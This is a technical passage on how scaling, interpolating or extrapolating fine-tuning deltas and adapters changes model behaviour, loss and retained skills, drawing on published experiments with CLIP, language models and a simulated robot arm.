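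The first-order term dominates when the delta is small relative to the curvature that H describes. Making the delta ten times smaller makes the first-order term ten times smaller and the second-order term a hundred times smaller. A low-rank delta can still be large, even at rank 1. At the midpoint, z(0.5) differs from the average of z(0) and z(1) by at most one eighth of the largest second derivative, in magnitude, between 0 and 1. In the example with two doubling layers, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the difference is exactly 0.25.

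An argument in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) suggests why fine-tuning might meet this condition more often than pretraining. The argument uses a three-layer network without activation functions, in which training changes two of the layers. After one training step, the only term beyond first order is proportional to the square of the error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If a pretrained model can nearly do the task, its error signal is small, and the square is smaller still. By this reasoning, an adapter for politeness should behave more linearly if the base model can already write politely when asked.

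Large fine-tunes can fail the condition. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fully fine-tuned three versions of CLIP on eight image-classification tasks. Accuracy was significantly lower for all three versions when they kept only the first-order effect of each delta. When they added all eight deltas to one version, ViT-B/32, average accuracy rose from 48.4 to 71.4 per cent in the real network. The first-order approximation reached only 57.1 per cent, little more than a third of that improvement, even with the best coefficient chosen for each.

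Adding and scaling deltas still worked in these models, so success at either does not prove that outputs are linear in c. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the success to "weight disentanglement", meaning that each delta changes the outputs only for its own task's inputs. Weight disentanglement does not require that change to be proportional to c.

Training can also keep the fine-tune close to its base. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on the distance from the base weights and proved a bound on the gap between the resulting model and a linearized version of it. They tested this with rank-8 LoRA adapters on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights. When the task was judging whether sentences were acceptable English, a moderate penalty reduced the distance from 0.96 to 0.35 and the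 gap in outputs from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy barely changed. On movie-review sentiment, the weakest penalty reduced the distance from 2.52 to 1.59 but the gap grew from 2.79 to 3.40, so distance from the base is at best a rough guide to linearity. The gap reflects differences in training as well as curvature, because the two models were trained separately.

### Linearized fine-tuning

Linearized fine-tuning, also called tangent-space fine-tuning, makes the outputs linear by construction. It replaces the network with its first-order approximation,

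f_lin(x; c) = f(x; W0) + c g·Δ

and trains Δ within that approximation. Half the coefficient then gives exactly half the change in every raw output. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that this usually came close to ordinary fine-tuning on single tasks. With all eight deltas added, it did better, with 76.5 per cent accuracy on ViT-B/32 compared with 71.4 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the guarantee applies only inside the linearized model. Loading the same delta into the ordinary network brings back all the higher-order terms.

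Linearization also takes more computation, because each output requires a derivative as well as the usual calculation. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Multi-Task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization*, put the computation for linearizing a whole model at two to three times that of ordinary fine-tuning and inference. They proposed linearizing only the adapter, a method they call L-LoRA. Their equation makes the output linear in the changes in A and B from their starting values. With the usual starting values, only the change in B contributes.

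L-LoRA combined adapters for different tasks better than ordinary LoRA on both images and text. Both teams developed their methods to combine tasks, not to adjust the strength of a single trait.

### Log-odds and probabilities

Even a perfectly linearized language model does not have linear behaviour. Its raw outputs, called logits, are scores for each possible next token. A function called softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total to produce probabilities. With only two possible answers, one of which shows the trait, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of the trait-bearing answer. If the log-odds are z, that answer has probability

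p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds from −6 to +2, and they are exactly linear in c, so z = −6 + 8c.

| c | Log-odds | Probability of the trait-bearing answer | Answer under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.0025 | ordinary |
| 0.25 | −4 | 0.018 | ordinary |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.12 | ordinary |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | trait-bearing |

The midpoint, c = 0.5, gives half the change in log-odds but only 13 per cent of the change in probability. The probability reaches half its total change at about c = 0.72. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option, switches answers only at c = 0.75.

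Other starting points give other results. If the log-odds rose from −2 to 6, half strength would give 87 per cent of the change in probability. If they rose from −1 to 1, it would give exactly half. Since the base model's log-odds vary from prompt to prompt, a single adapter can produce all these results.

The same mathematics appears in work on activation steering, which adds a vector to a network's internal activations instead of changing its weights. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), where M is fixed for each token, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise derives log-odds that change linearly with steering strength. Both derivations assume a form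 of linearity inside the network, so they cannot show that a particular fine-tune has it.

There is some evidence that logits change almost linearly when the weights of fine-tuned language models are interpolated. Rofin and colleagues interpolated the weights of their positive and negative GPT-2 models. They also tried mixing the two models' logits instead, which makes the logits linear in the coefficient by construction. For coefficients from 0 to 1, both methods gave almost the same curve for the positivity of the text. These curves average over many texts, so differences on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

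Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of most tokens changed almost linearly during reinforcement learning. A straight line typically explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in each of 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Most individual weights also moved in nearly straight lines, so the training path resembled the interpolation line. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, a straight line typically explained only about 40 per cent of the variance in the weights.

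Supervised fine-tuning may also be less likely than training on rewards to give linear log-odds. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines repetition and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. It approximates the probability of each behaviour as an S-shaped function of a few internal coordinates. Supervised fine-tuning substantially moved and rotated the directions that define these coordinates, while training on rewards left them mostly in place. A straight-line approximation based on the original directions is less reliable once they rotate. The study compared training checkpoints and did not interpolate between them, so the implication for trait adapters is only a plausible guess.

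### From single tokens to whole answers

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the log-probability of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses such sums to compare models. Because the changes add up, an adapter that barely changes the probability of each token can greatly change the probability of a long answer. If full strength raises the log-probability of each of an answer's 100 tokens by 0.05, the whole answer becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. If half strength raises each by 0.025, the answer becomes about 12 times as likely.

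Early tokens can also change the rest of an answer. Suppose a reply to a complaint opens with either "I'm sorry" or "That's", and that 90 per cent of replies with the first opening are courteous, against 10 per cent with the second. If the adapter changes only the choice of opening, and the probability of "I'm sorry" follows the table above, the share of courteous replies is about 10 per cent at c = 0, 20 per cent at c = 0.5 and 80 per cent at c = 1. The adapter affects the later tokens only through the opening. Under greedy decoding, c = 0.74 and c = 0.76 could produce entirely different replies from almost identical probabilities.

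Wang, Liu and colleagues measured log-probabilities on a fixed set of texts that the base model had written, so this kind of branching could not occur. Their nearly linear results do not rule out abrupt changes in the text that a model generates on its own.

Averaging over prompts can hide these abrupt changes. Suppose full strength adds 8 to the log-odds on every prompt, and the starting values are spread evenly between −8 and 0. Under greedy decoding, the answer to each prompt switches abruptly from the base's to the fine-tune's, but the switching points are spread evenly between c = 0 and c = 1. The share of trait-bearing answers therefore rises linearly with c. At the midpoint, half the prompts get the fine-tune's answer and the other half get the base's, with no answers of intermediate politeness.

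### All-or-nothing scores

The scoring method can also add nonlinearity. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, the expected score is roughly p to the power L. This approximation treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false.

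The same calculation applies to a sweep over c. Suppose p rises linearly from 0.5 at the base to 0.9 at the fine-tune, so that it is 0.7 at the midpoint. The chance of getting five tokens right is then 3 per cent at the base, 17 per cent at the midpoint and 59 per cent at the fine-tune, so the midpoint shows only a quarter of the improvement. With ten tokens, it shows only 8 per cent of the improvement. If we count errors instead, the expected number of wrong tokens out of five is 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the midpoint shows exactly half the improvement. A judge who calls a reply polite only if it contains a greeting, an expression of thanks and no blunt sentence applies the same kind of all-or-nothing rule.

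Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump as the models grew, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match with the correct text, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability.

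Small test sets make the effect worse. The smaller GPT-3 models had seemed unable to do the arithmetic at all, but their accuracy was above chance when measured on more questions. In the log-odds example, a sample of 100 answers from the base model has a 78 per cent chance of containing none that show the trait. At c = 0.25, where the trait is about seven times as common, the chance is still 16 per cent.

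Later work disputed how much the choice of metric explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints from pretraining on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer, improved only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the warning about metrics but still reports discontinuous behaviour. All-or-nothing metrics can still be appropriate, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues did not reject their use. For example, a yes-or-no measure suits someone who needs to know whether an email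 contains an insult.

These studies compare models of different sizes or at different stages of training, whereas a sweep over c changes the weights continuously. If the network uses only continuous operations, its probabilities for a fixed prompt also change continuously. A true jump must therefore come from decoding, scoring, rounded weights or a hard switch inside the network, such as a router that sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks. A steep but continuous change can still look like a jump if the tested values of c are far apart.

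### The shapes to expect

A plot of behaviour against c should be nearly straight when the delta is small enough for the first-order term to dominate and the log-odds stay within about one unit of zero. It can also be straight when many prompts switch at different values of c, as in the averaging example. Testing prompts individually distinguishes the two cases.

When the log-odds rise steadily from far below zero to far above it, the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, steep where the log-odds are near zero, and then flat again. If the fine-tune's log-odds are only slightly above zero, as in the table, the range from c = 0 to c = 1 covers only the lower part of the S, and the upper part lies beyond c = 1.

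The trait score plateaus when a probability is close to 1, a normalization layer has absorbed most of the change, or the score has reached its maximum. Raising c further still changes the weights, so it can alter other behaviour.

A curve can also reverse direction, even with linear logits, if there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a blunt reply has a logit of 4 at every value of the interpolation coefficient c, a mildly polite reply has 2 + 6c, and an effusive reply has −4 + 14c. The probability of the mild reply is 0.12 at the base, 0.67 at the midpoint and 0.12 at the fine-tune, because the effusive reply overtakes it. Opposing changes in different layers can also cause a reversal, as can a loss barrier, which is a region between the two models where the loss is higher than expected from the endpoints.

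Reversals can also occur beyond c = 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues drew a line from the weights at the start of training through those at step 300, then extended it. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose until about the point on the line corresponding to step 900 (c = 3), then fell. They attribute the fall to errors in the estimated direction, which grow as c increases.

A delta from a different base model can make the response even less regular. *DART* (2026) applied adapters for video generators to models that produce video in fewer steps, and measured how much of each adapter's effect survived. The average score was 0 without the adapters, 0.07 at a coefficient of 0.25, 0.004 at 0.5, 0.12 at 0.75 and −0.46 at full strength. The adapters were not trained on these models, so a coefficient of 1 did not reproduce an existing fine-tune.

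## What happens to the loss between the two models and beyond them

A model at the midpoint between two trained networks has not itself been trained, and it usually fails if the two networks are unrelated. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using input weights of 1 and −1. A second network with input weights of −1 and 1 computes the same function, because the order of the units doesn't matter. Averaging the two networks makes both input weights zero, so the midpoint outputs zero for every x, even though both original networks are exactly correct.

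A fine-tune usually avoids this problem because it keeps its base model's arrangement of units. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) tested how much this matters in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Wang compared the feed-forward weights in one of the repeated transformer blocks that make up the network with those of the instruction-tuned version. Their cosine similarity was about 1.000, where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. When Wang shuffled the base block's hidden units and rearranged the connecting weights so that the block still computed the same function, the similarity fell to 0.002.

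### Loss barriers and connected models

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much worse a network gets along the line between two others. If L is the loss or error and W(c) is the model at coefficient c, the height of the barrier is

max L(W(c)) − ½[L(W0) + L(W1)]

where the maximum is over all c from 0 to 1. Two networks are linearly mode connected if this height is about zero. In practice, Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced points on each line and accepted any rise in error below 2 percentage points.

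They made two copies of a randomly initialized image classifier and trained both on the same pictures in different random orders. For all but the smallest network, error rose to the level of random guessing when they interpolated between the two trained copies. They then tried training a single network for a while before copying it. When they waited until 3 per cent of the way through training for ResNet-20, or 20 per cent for ResNet-50, the copies ended up linearly connected, meaning that error rose little or not at all between them. In two of the networks, they also reset the schedule so that copies split late trained for as long after the split as copies split at the start, and this made no difference.

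Fine-tuning starts from a fully pretrained network, so one would expect the fine-tune to stay connected to its base. The analogy with Frankle and colleagues' experiment is imperfect, because they trained both copies on the same task, whereas fine-tuning introduces new data.

Their formula also assumes that the two ends are about equally good. If the base has a loss of 3 and the fine-tune has a loss of 2, the highest point on the line is at least 3 and the average of the ends is 2.5. The formula then gives a barrier of at least 0.5, even if the loss slopes evenly from one end to the other. *Model Merging* (2026), an account of methods for combining networks, still measures from this average. For a base and its fine-tune, it is more informative to measure the height above a straight line between the two losses:

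max {L(W(c)) − [(1 − c)L(W0) + cL(W1)]}

This is zero if the loss stays on or below the straight line between its values at the two ends, and positive if it rises above that line anywhere. The two formulas agree when the ends have equal losses.

### Why the loss tends to sag

Curvature explains why a sag is more likely than a bump when the delta is small. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so the leading effect of a small change to the weights is second-order. In *Lost in the Non-Convex Loss Landscape*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) approximate the rise in loss after a small change δ as ½δᵀHδ, where H now describes the curvature of the loss. In a flat region H is small, so small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

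Suppose the fine-tune is at a minimum of the loss on its own training data and the approximation holds all the way back to the base. The model at coefficient c is then (1 − c)ΔW away from the fine-tune, so

L(c) = L(1) + (1 − c)²[L(0) − L(1)]

At the midpoint, the model keeps three quarters of the improvement in loss from fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, if the base is at a minimum of the loss on general text, fine-tuning raises that loss in proportion to c², so the midpoint has only a quarter of the increase. In this idealized case, the loss curve is convex and lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so there is no barrier between the two models.

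Real models follow this only roughly, since training usually stops short of a minimum and large deltas leave the region where the approximation holds. The YOLOX detector's score fell about three times as far in the second step back towards the base as in the first, but it would have fallen only 1.7 times as far if accuracy had followed the same bowl-shaped curve.

### Tests on language models

Wang tested seven pairs of released language models. Five consisted of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The other two paired Qwen2.5-1.5B with versions that its developers had further pretrained on code or mathematics. Wang interpolated one transformer block at a time, leaving the rest of the tuned model unchanged, and then all the blocks together. Wang measured the loss at eleven settings on 24 passages of 512 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

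The table gives the largest rise above the tuned model's loss, in nats. A loss in nats is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each correct token.

| Base model | Further training | Largest rise, one block | Largest rise, all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction tuning | 0.0000 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | instruction tuning | 0.0004 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | instruction tuning | 0.0016 | 0.00 |
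| Qwen2.5-1.5B | instruction tuning | 0.0062 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | instruction tuning | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | more pretraining, mathematics | 6.52 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | more pretraining, code | 9.09 | 6.73 |

In the first four pairs, the loss fell steadily from the instruction-tuned model to the base model, where it was 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. The base model therefore gave the correct tokens about 4 to 9 per cent more probability than the tuned model did, as expected on text that resembles pretraining data.

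Wang calls the large rises in the other three pairs barriers, but the table gives them relative to the tuned model alone. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss climbed from 3.22 nats at the tuned end to 5.91 at the base end, so the rise of 2.68 nats is the difference between the two ends, with no sign of a peak between them. The loss at the base end is also far too high for a working base model, since 5.91 nats corresponds to choosing at random among about 370 tokens. Wang describes interpolating only the transformer blocks, so this end probably combined the base's blocks with the tuned model's embeddings and output layer. The single-block results fit that explanation. Replacing only the last block, next to the output layer, raised the loss by 2.76 nats, while replacing any single block well inside the network barely changed it.

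The rises for the code and mathematics models are harder to interpret, because Wang does not give the losses at both ends. They can't be simple differences between the released models, because both derivatives share their base with the Qwen2.5-1.5B instruction-tuned model, and in that pair the base end had a slightly lower loss than the tuned end. Either the loss peaks partway between the two models, which would be a true barrier, or the base's blocks stop working when attached to the derivative's embeddings and output layer. Wang describes the loss as rising from the derivative to the base, which suggests the second explanation. In both derivatives, the block next to the embeddings also caused the largest rise on its own.

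These derivatives had moved much further from their base than the instruction-tuned models had. Averaged over the matrices, the delta was 36 per cent as large as the base weights for the code model and 47 per cent for the mathematics model, compared with 0.6 per cent for Mistral-7B and 4.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Continued pretraining can thus move a fine-tune too far from its base for their blocks to be mixed safely.

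The study also used only about 12,000 tokens of text, and its discussion section lists loss measurements along the path as future work, although the results section reports them. It concerns full fine-tuning rather than an adapter. The instruction-tuning deltas in three sizes of Qwen2.5 are not low-rank, since Wang found that compressing the delta into LoRA form with an error of at most 5 per cent would usually take more storage than the original block.

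Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, found smooth paths when working with distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Each student began as a copy of its teacher with every other layer removed, then trained on one billion tokens. They interpolated between base and post-trained teachers, and separately between the corresponding students. Neither kind of path had a sharp loss barrier, and the accuracy of the students' generated answers also changed smoothly. Interpolating between the students is a harder test than interpolating between a base model and its direct fine-tune, because each student had lost half its layers and the two were trained separately.

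The direction of the slope depended on the test text. On the Pile, a general pretraining collection, the loss rose towards the post-trained models. The curves differed on instruction-following and reasoning data, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to each model having a lower loss on text that suits it. Two models can therefore be called connected only with respect to particular test data.

### What a flat loss can hide

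The loss is an average over many tokens, so a large change in a rare behaviour can have little effect on it. Suppose a behaviour involves one token in a thousand, and the model's loss on those tokens rises by 2 nats. Their probability falls to about one seventh, but the average loss rises by only 0.002 nats. That is less than the largest single-block rise among Wang's four flat pairs.

The test text may also have no situations where the behaviour would appear. Wikipedia articles do not include replies to angry customers, so an adapter could make such replies much more courteous without affecting the loss on WikiText. Even in text that contains such replies, a courteous answer and a blunt one can be equally predictable.

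In Wang's experiments with Mistral-7B, replacing all 32 blocks of the instruction-tuned model with the base model's blocks slightly lowered the loss on WikiText. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose only slightly, from 61.1 to 61.5 per cent, while the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 59.3 to 51.7 per cent. The replies to twelve test prompts remained coherent, but the model tended to continue the text instead of following instructions. The loss did not reflect this weakening of instruction following, the main behaviour that instruction tuning is meant to teach.

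Training may have passed through regions of high loss that the straight line between the two models avoids, so a smooth loss curve along that line does not show that training went smoothly.

### Going beyond the fine-tune

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) distinguishes reversal, at coefficients below 0, from extrapolation, at coefficients above 1. Extrapolation can strengthen a learned change because training often stops before the change has reached its best size. If a score is still rising along the delta at c = 1, increasing c slightly should raise it further. This is the first-order approximation from the previous section, taken at the fine-tune instead of the base.

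Extrapolation eventually fails because the higher-order terms grow faster than the linear one. If a delta scaled by c has a benefit of c and does 0.2c² of damage to the rest of the model, the net benefit is 0.8 at c = 1, peaks at 1.25 when c = 2.5, and returns to zero at c = 5. If the damage coefficient is 0.6 instead, the peak comes at c = 0.83, so any extrapolation past c = 1 makes the model worse.

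Extrapolation can also produce a model with a higher loss than either of the two models, which interpolation cannot do if the loss along the line is bowl-shaped. In the idealized formula above, the loss on the fine-tuning data at c = 1.5 is the same as at c = 0.5, and by c = 2 it has returned to the base model's level. Reversal raises the loss more. At c = −0.5, it is already 2.25 times as far above the fine-tune's loss as the base model's is.

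### Extrapolating preference-tuned models

The best-known test of extrapolation in language models is ExPO, which *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied to models tuned on human preferences. Developers usually fine-tune such a model to imitate example answers, then train it to favour the answers people prefer, either with a reward model that scores its answers or directly on pairs of better and worse ones. In ExPO, the imitation-trained model serves as the base and the preference-tuned model as the fine-tune.

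Zheng and colleagues expected extrapolation to help here because preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty can stop the model before it reaches the best point along its delta. It also keeps the delta small, which makes the first-order approximation more plausible.

They tested twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. For each model, they tried values of c from 1.1 to 1.5 and kept the value that produced the highest-scoring answers according to a separate reward model. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The largest gain in the length-controlled version, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, was from 21.2 to 25.7 per cent. InternLM2-20B gained 10.1 points without that correction but only 2.4 with it, so much of its apparent improvement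 probably came from writing longer answers.

In a controlled experiment, they trained versions of one model on different amounts of preference data and then extrapolated each.

| Preference data used | Length-controlled win rate at c = 1 | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The extrapolated model, which used a fifth of the data, beat the fully trained one. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), the published version of the work, reports a similar result for a model trained for a fifth of the steps.

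The small gain at 40 per cent shows how extrapolation can go wrong. The preferred answers in the training data averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model could learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the 40 per cent model even slightly, its answers became much longer without a lasting improvement in reward. Raising the learning rate or training for more passes over the data had a similar effect. Extrapolation amplifies everything in the delta, including any unintended changes.

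ExPO did not work for every pair of models. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward score, as did extrapolating from one fine-tune through another that did not descend from it. When the two fine-tunes had different base models, the extrapolated model could collapse entirely. Zheng and colleagues suggest that imitation training does not naturally optimize for human preference, so its delta need not point towards higher reward. Many trait adapters are also trained by imitation, but this experiment measured general preference, so it does not show whether extrapolating a politeness adapter makes a model more polite.

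Extrapolated weights can also differ greatly from those that longer training would produce. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fitted a straight line to the first 75 steps of reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model, then compared its predictions with the actual weights up to step 500. By then, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes had fallen from 0.72 to 0.35, and the predicted change had grown from 1.26 to 2.70 times the size of the actual one. If the step-500 figures are treated as single values for the whole model, the prediction moved about the right distance in the right direction, but also about two and a half times that distance in directions that training had not taken. Such a model can still perform well, as Wang, Liu and colleagues found on competition mathematics at moderate values of c, but its performance has to be tested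 directly.

The usable range of coefficients varies with the model and the task. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) examines code-writing models trained by reinforcement learning, along a line that trades correctness against efficiency. Extrapolating beyond the trained models continued the same trade-off, most cleanly when a 32-billion-weight model worked as a coding agent. When the model only reasoned about the problem, the results were more scattered and deteriorated sooner at extreme coefficients. A 7-billion-weight model had a narrower stable range, and at one end most failures came from answers in the wrong format.

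## Trading new skills against old ones at intermediate settings

Fine-tuning usually makes a model better at one thing and worse at others, and as c rises, the gain and the losses rarely grow at the same rate. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model to match photographs with the names of 200 kinds of bird. They then moved its weights back towards the pretrained model in steps of a quarter, and tested each version on those birds and on 348 other kinds that were not in the training set. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each version matched with the correct name.

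| c | Birds in the training set | Other birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 71.6 |

A quarter of the weight change brought nine tenths of the improvement on the trained birds, and going past half brought no further improvement. Performance on the other birds fell by 0.7 points at half strength and 11.4 points at full strength. This was a full fine-tune of one model from one training run, so the best value of c could easily differ elsewhere, but a recovery of more than ten points at half strength is unlikely to be due to chance.

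On a harder test, the midpoint scored higher than both the base model and the fine-tune. Onda and colleagues replaced each bird's name with a description of its features, such as its colours. With descriptions of the trained birds, the base model scored 34.4 per cent, the fine-tune 31.1 and the midpoint 36.0. With descriptions of the other birds, the scores were 13.9, 13.7 and 15.1 respectively.

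### Why the last part of the change costs the most

The bowl-shaped loss curves in the previous section imply roughly this pattern. In that idealized case, the improvement still missing on the new task is proportional to (1 − c)², and the damage to old abilities is proportional to c². Lowering c from 1 to 0.9 therefore loses 1 per cent of the improvement on the new task but undoes 19 per cent of the damage.

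Suppose the full improvement is worth 1 and the damage at full strength is worth k in the same units. The net benefit at c is then

1 − (1 − c)² − kc²

which is highest at c = 1/(1 + k). Full strength is best if there is no damage. If the damage is a quarter as large as the improvement, the best setting is 0.8, and if they are equal it is 0.5. In the bird experiment, the damage was about five times the improvement, which gives c = 0.16 if a point on either test is worth the same. Of the values that Onda and colleagues tried, 0.25 has the highest total.

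The value of k depends on what the model is for. A nature reserve that has only the 200 species the model was trained on can ignore the last column of the table. The formula also describes loss, and accuracy follows loss only loosely.

Onda and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved in a larger set of training runs. Models whose weights moved further between their peak at recognizing unfamiliar classes from descriptions and their highest accuracy on the new task lost more of their ability to name unfamiliar classes, with a correlation of 0.73. Movement before that peak had no consistent relationship with how much the models gained. These are associations across quite different models, so they do not establish that distance causes the loss, but they fit the idea that the later movement does more harm than good.

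### From image classifiers to language models

For WiSE-FT, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They tested the averaged model on ImageNet and on five related collections of unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as sketches of the same objects. Accuracy on the related collections was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.6 points. They recommended a coefficient of 0.5 for people with no data for choosing one. The old ability in these tests was narrow, since the model still had to recognize mostly the same categories in pictures of a different style.

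Fleshman and Van Durme applied the idea to adapters for language models and called it partial adaptation. They wanted to teach a model facts from plain text, such as news articles from 2020, without damaging its ability to follow instructions. Their method uses two deltas, one for the new facts and one for instruction tuning. Scaling matters more here than with a single delta because the two together move the weights further from the base. If the deltas are equal in size and at right angles to each other, together they move the weights 1.41 times as far as either alone, and halving both reduces this to 0.71 times.

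To test for forgetting, they asked questions about the new texts and unrelated questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Scaling both deltas down improved the answers about the new texts, and scores on the unrelated questions matched or slightly exceeded the original instruction-tuned model's. However, a reply earned full marks if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so the scores measure factual recall and would not show whether an adapter had made the answers rambling.

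### A robot arm that carries things higher

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, trained a simulated robot arm to hold objects higher while carrying them. This behaviour can be measured as a height, unlike facts and bird names, which are either right or wrong. The arm's controller was OpenVLA-OFT, a model with seven billion weights that receives a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. These weights stayed frozen, and the adapters had between 8 and 384 trained parameters in total, far fewer than an ordinary LoRA adapter.

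They used a variant called TinyLoRA, which fixes nearly everything about the delta in advance:

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V contain the two largest singular values of the base matrix and their singular directions. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. With eight of these numbers in each of the model's 32 layers, the adapter has 256 parameters. Multiplying all these parameters by c multiplies the delta by exactly c.

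Carry height is the average height of the gripper while it holds an object, with more weight on moments when it is moving sideways quickly. The weighting stops the robot from raising its score by hovering or lifting the object straight up. Tcheng and Zhu trained the adapters on two tasks, putting a bowl on a cabinet and putting it on a plate. Training rewarded height in successful attempts and penalised failures, adjusting the penalty to keep the success rate at about 90 per cent or above. They tested retention on eight other tasks that the base model already knew. The reward included nothing to preserve performance on those tasks.

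The main example is a 256-parameter adapter trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts from the same starting position and reinforces the actions in the better ones. At full strength, the robot carried the bowl 65 millimetres higher, averaged over the two trained tasks, and succeeded in 93 per cent of its attempts at them. Its success rate on the eight held-out tasks fell from 0.96 to 0.54. At c = 0.60, the robot carried the bowl 32 millimetres higher and its held-out success rate was 0.93. This setting kept about half the added height and recovered 93 per cent of the lost held-out success rate.

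The curves differ from those in the bird experiment because the new behaviour had not levelled off. Half of the added height came from the last 40 per cent of the coefficient, probably because the reward kept rising with height, so training had no natural stopping point. The reduced setting was attractive because the damage came so late. If the damage had grown with c², the success rate at 0.60 would have been about 0.81. The damage may have come late because small changes in movement don't affect whether the robot completes a task until they are large enough to make the gripper miss.

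Each held-out success rate comes from 400 attempts, 50 for each task, so its random error is at most about 2.5 points, much smaller than the 39-point recovery. The experiment is weaker evidence of how other adapters would behave, because Tcheng and Zhu trained each adapter only once and did not use a real robot. The tendency to carry objects higher also transferred unevenly. At full strength, the adapter made the robot carry the bowl 54 millimetres higher when putting it on a stove, a task it wasn't trained on, but the effect was weak for wine bottles and for tasks with several steps.

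### Comparing adapters at the same cost

Comparing two adapters at full strength is arbitrary, because full strength depends on when each training run stopped. Tcheng and Zhu trained a second set of adapters by evolutionary search, which tries random variations of the parameters and moves towards the best ones. They then compared the two sets at matched retention, scaling each adapter until all had the same success rate on the held-out tasks.

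The table shows this for the two adapters with 256 parameters. Height scores are in units of the base model's spread in carry height, about 22 millimetres on the trained tasks.

| Training method | Height score at full strength | Held-out success at full strength | Height score at held-out success of 0.90 | Height score at held-out success of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.93 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.33 |
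| Evolutionary search | 5.78 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.33 |

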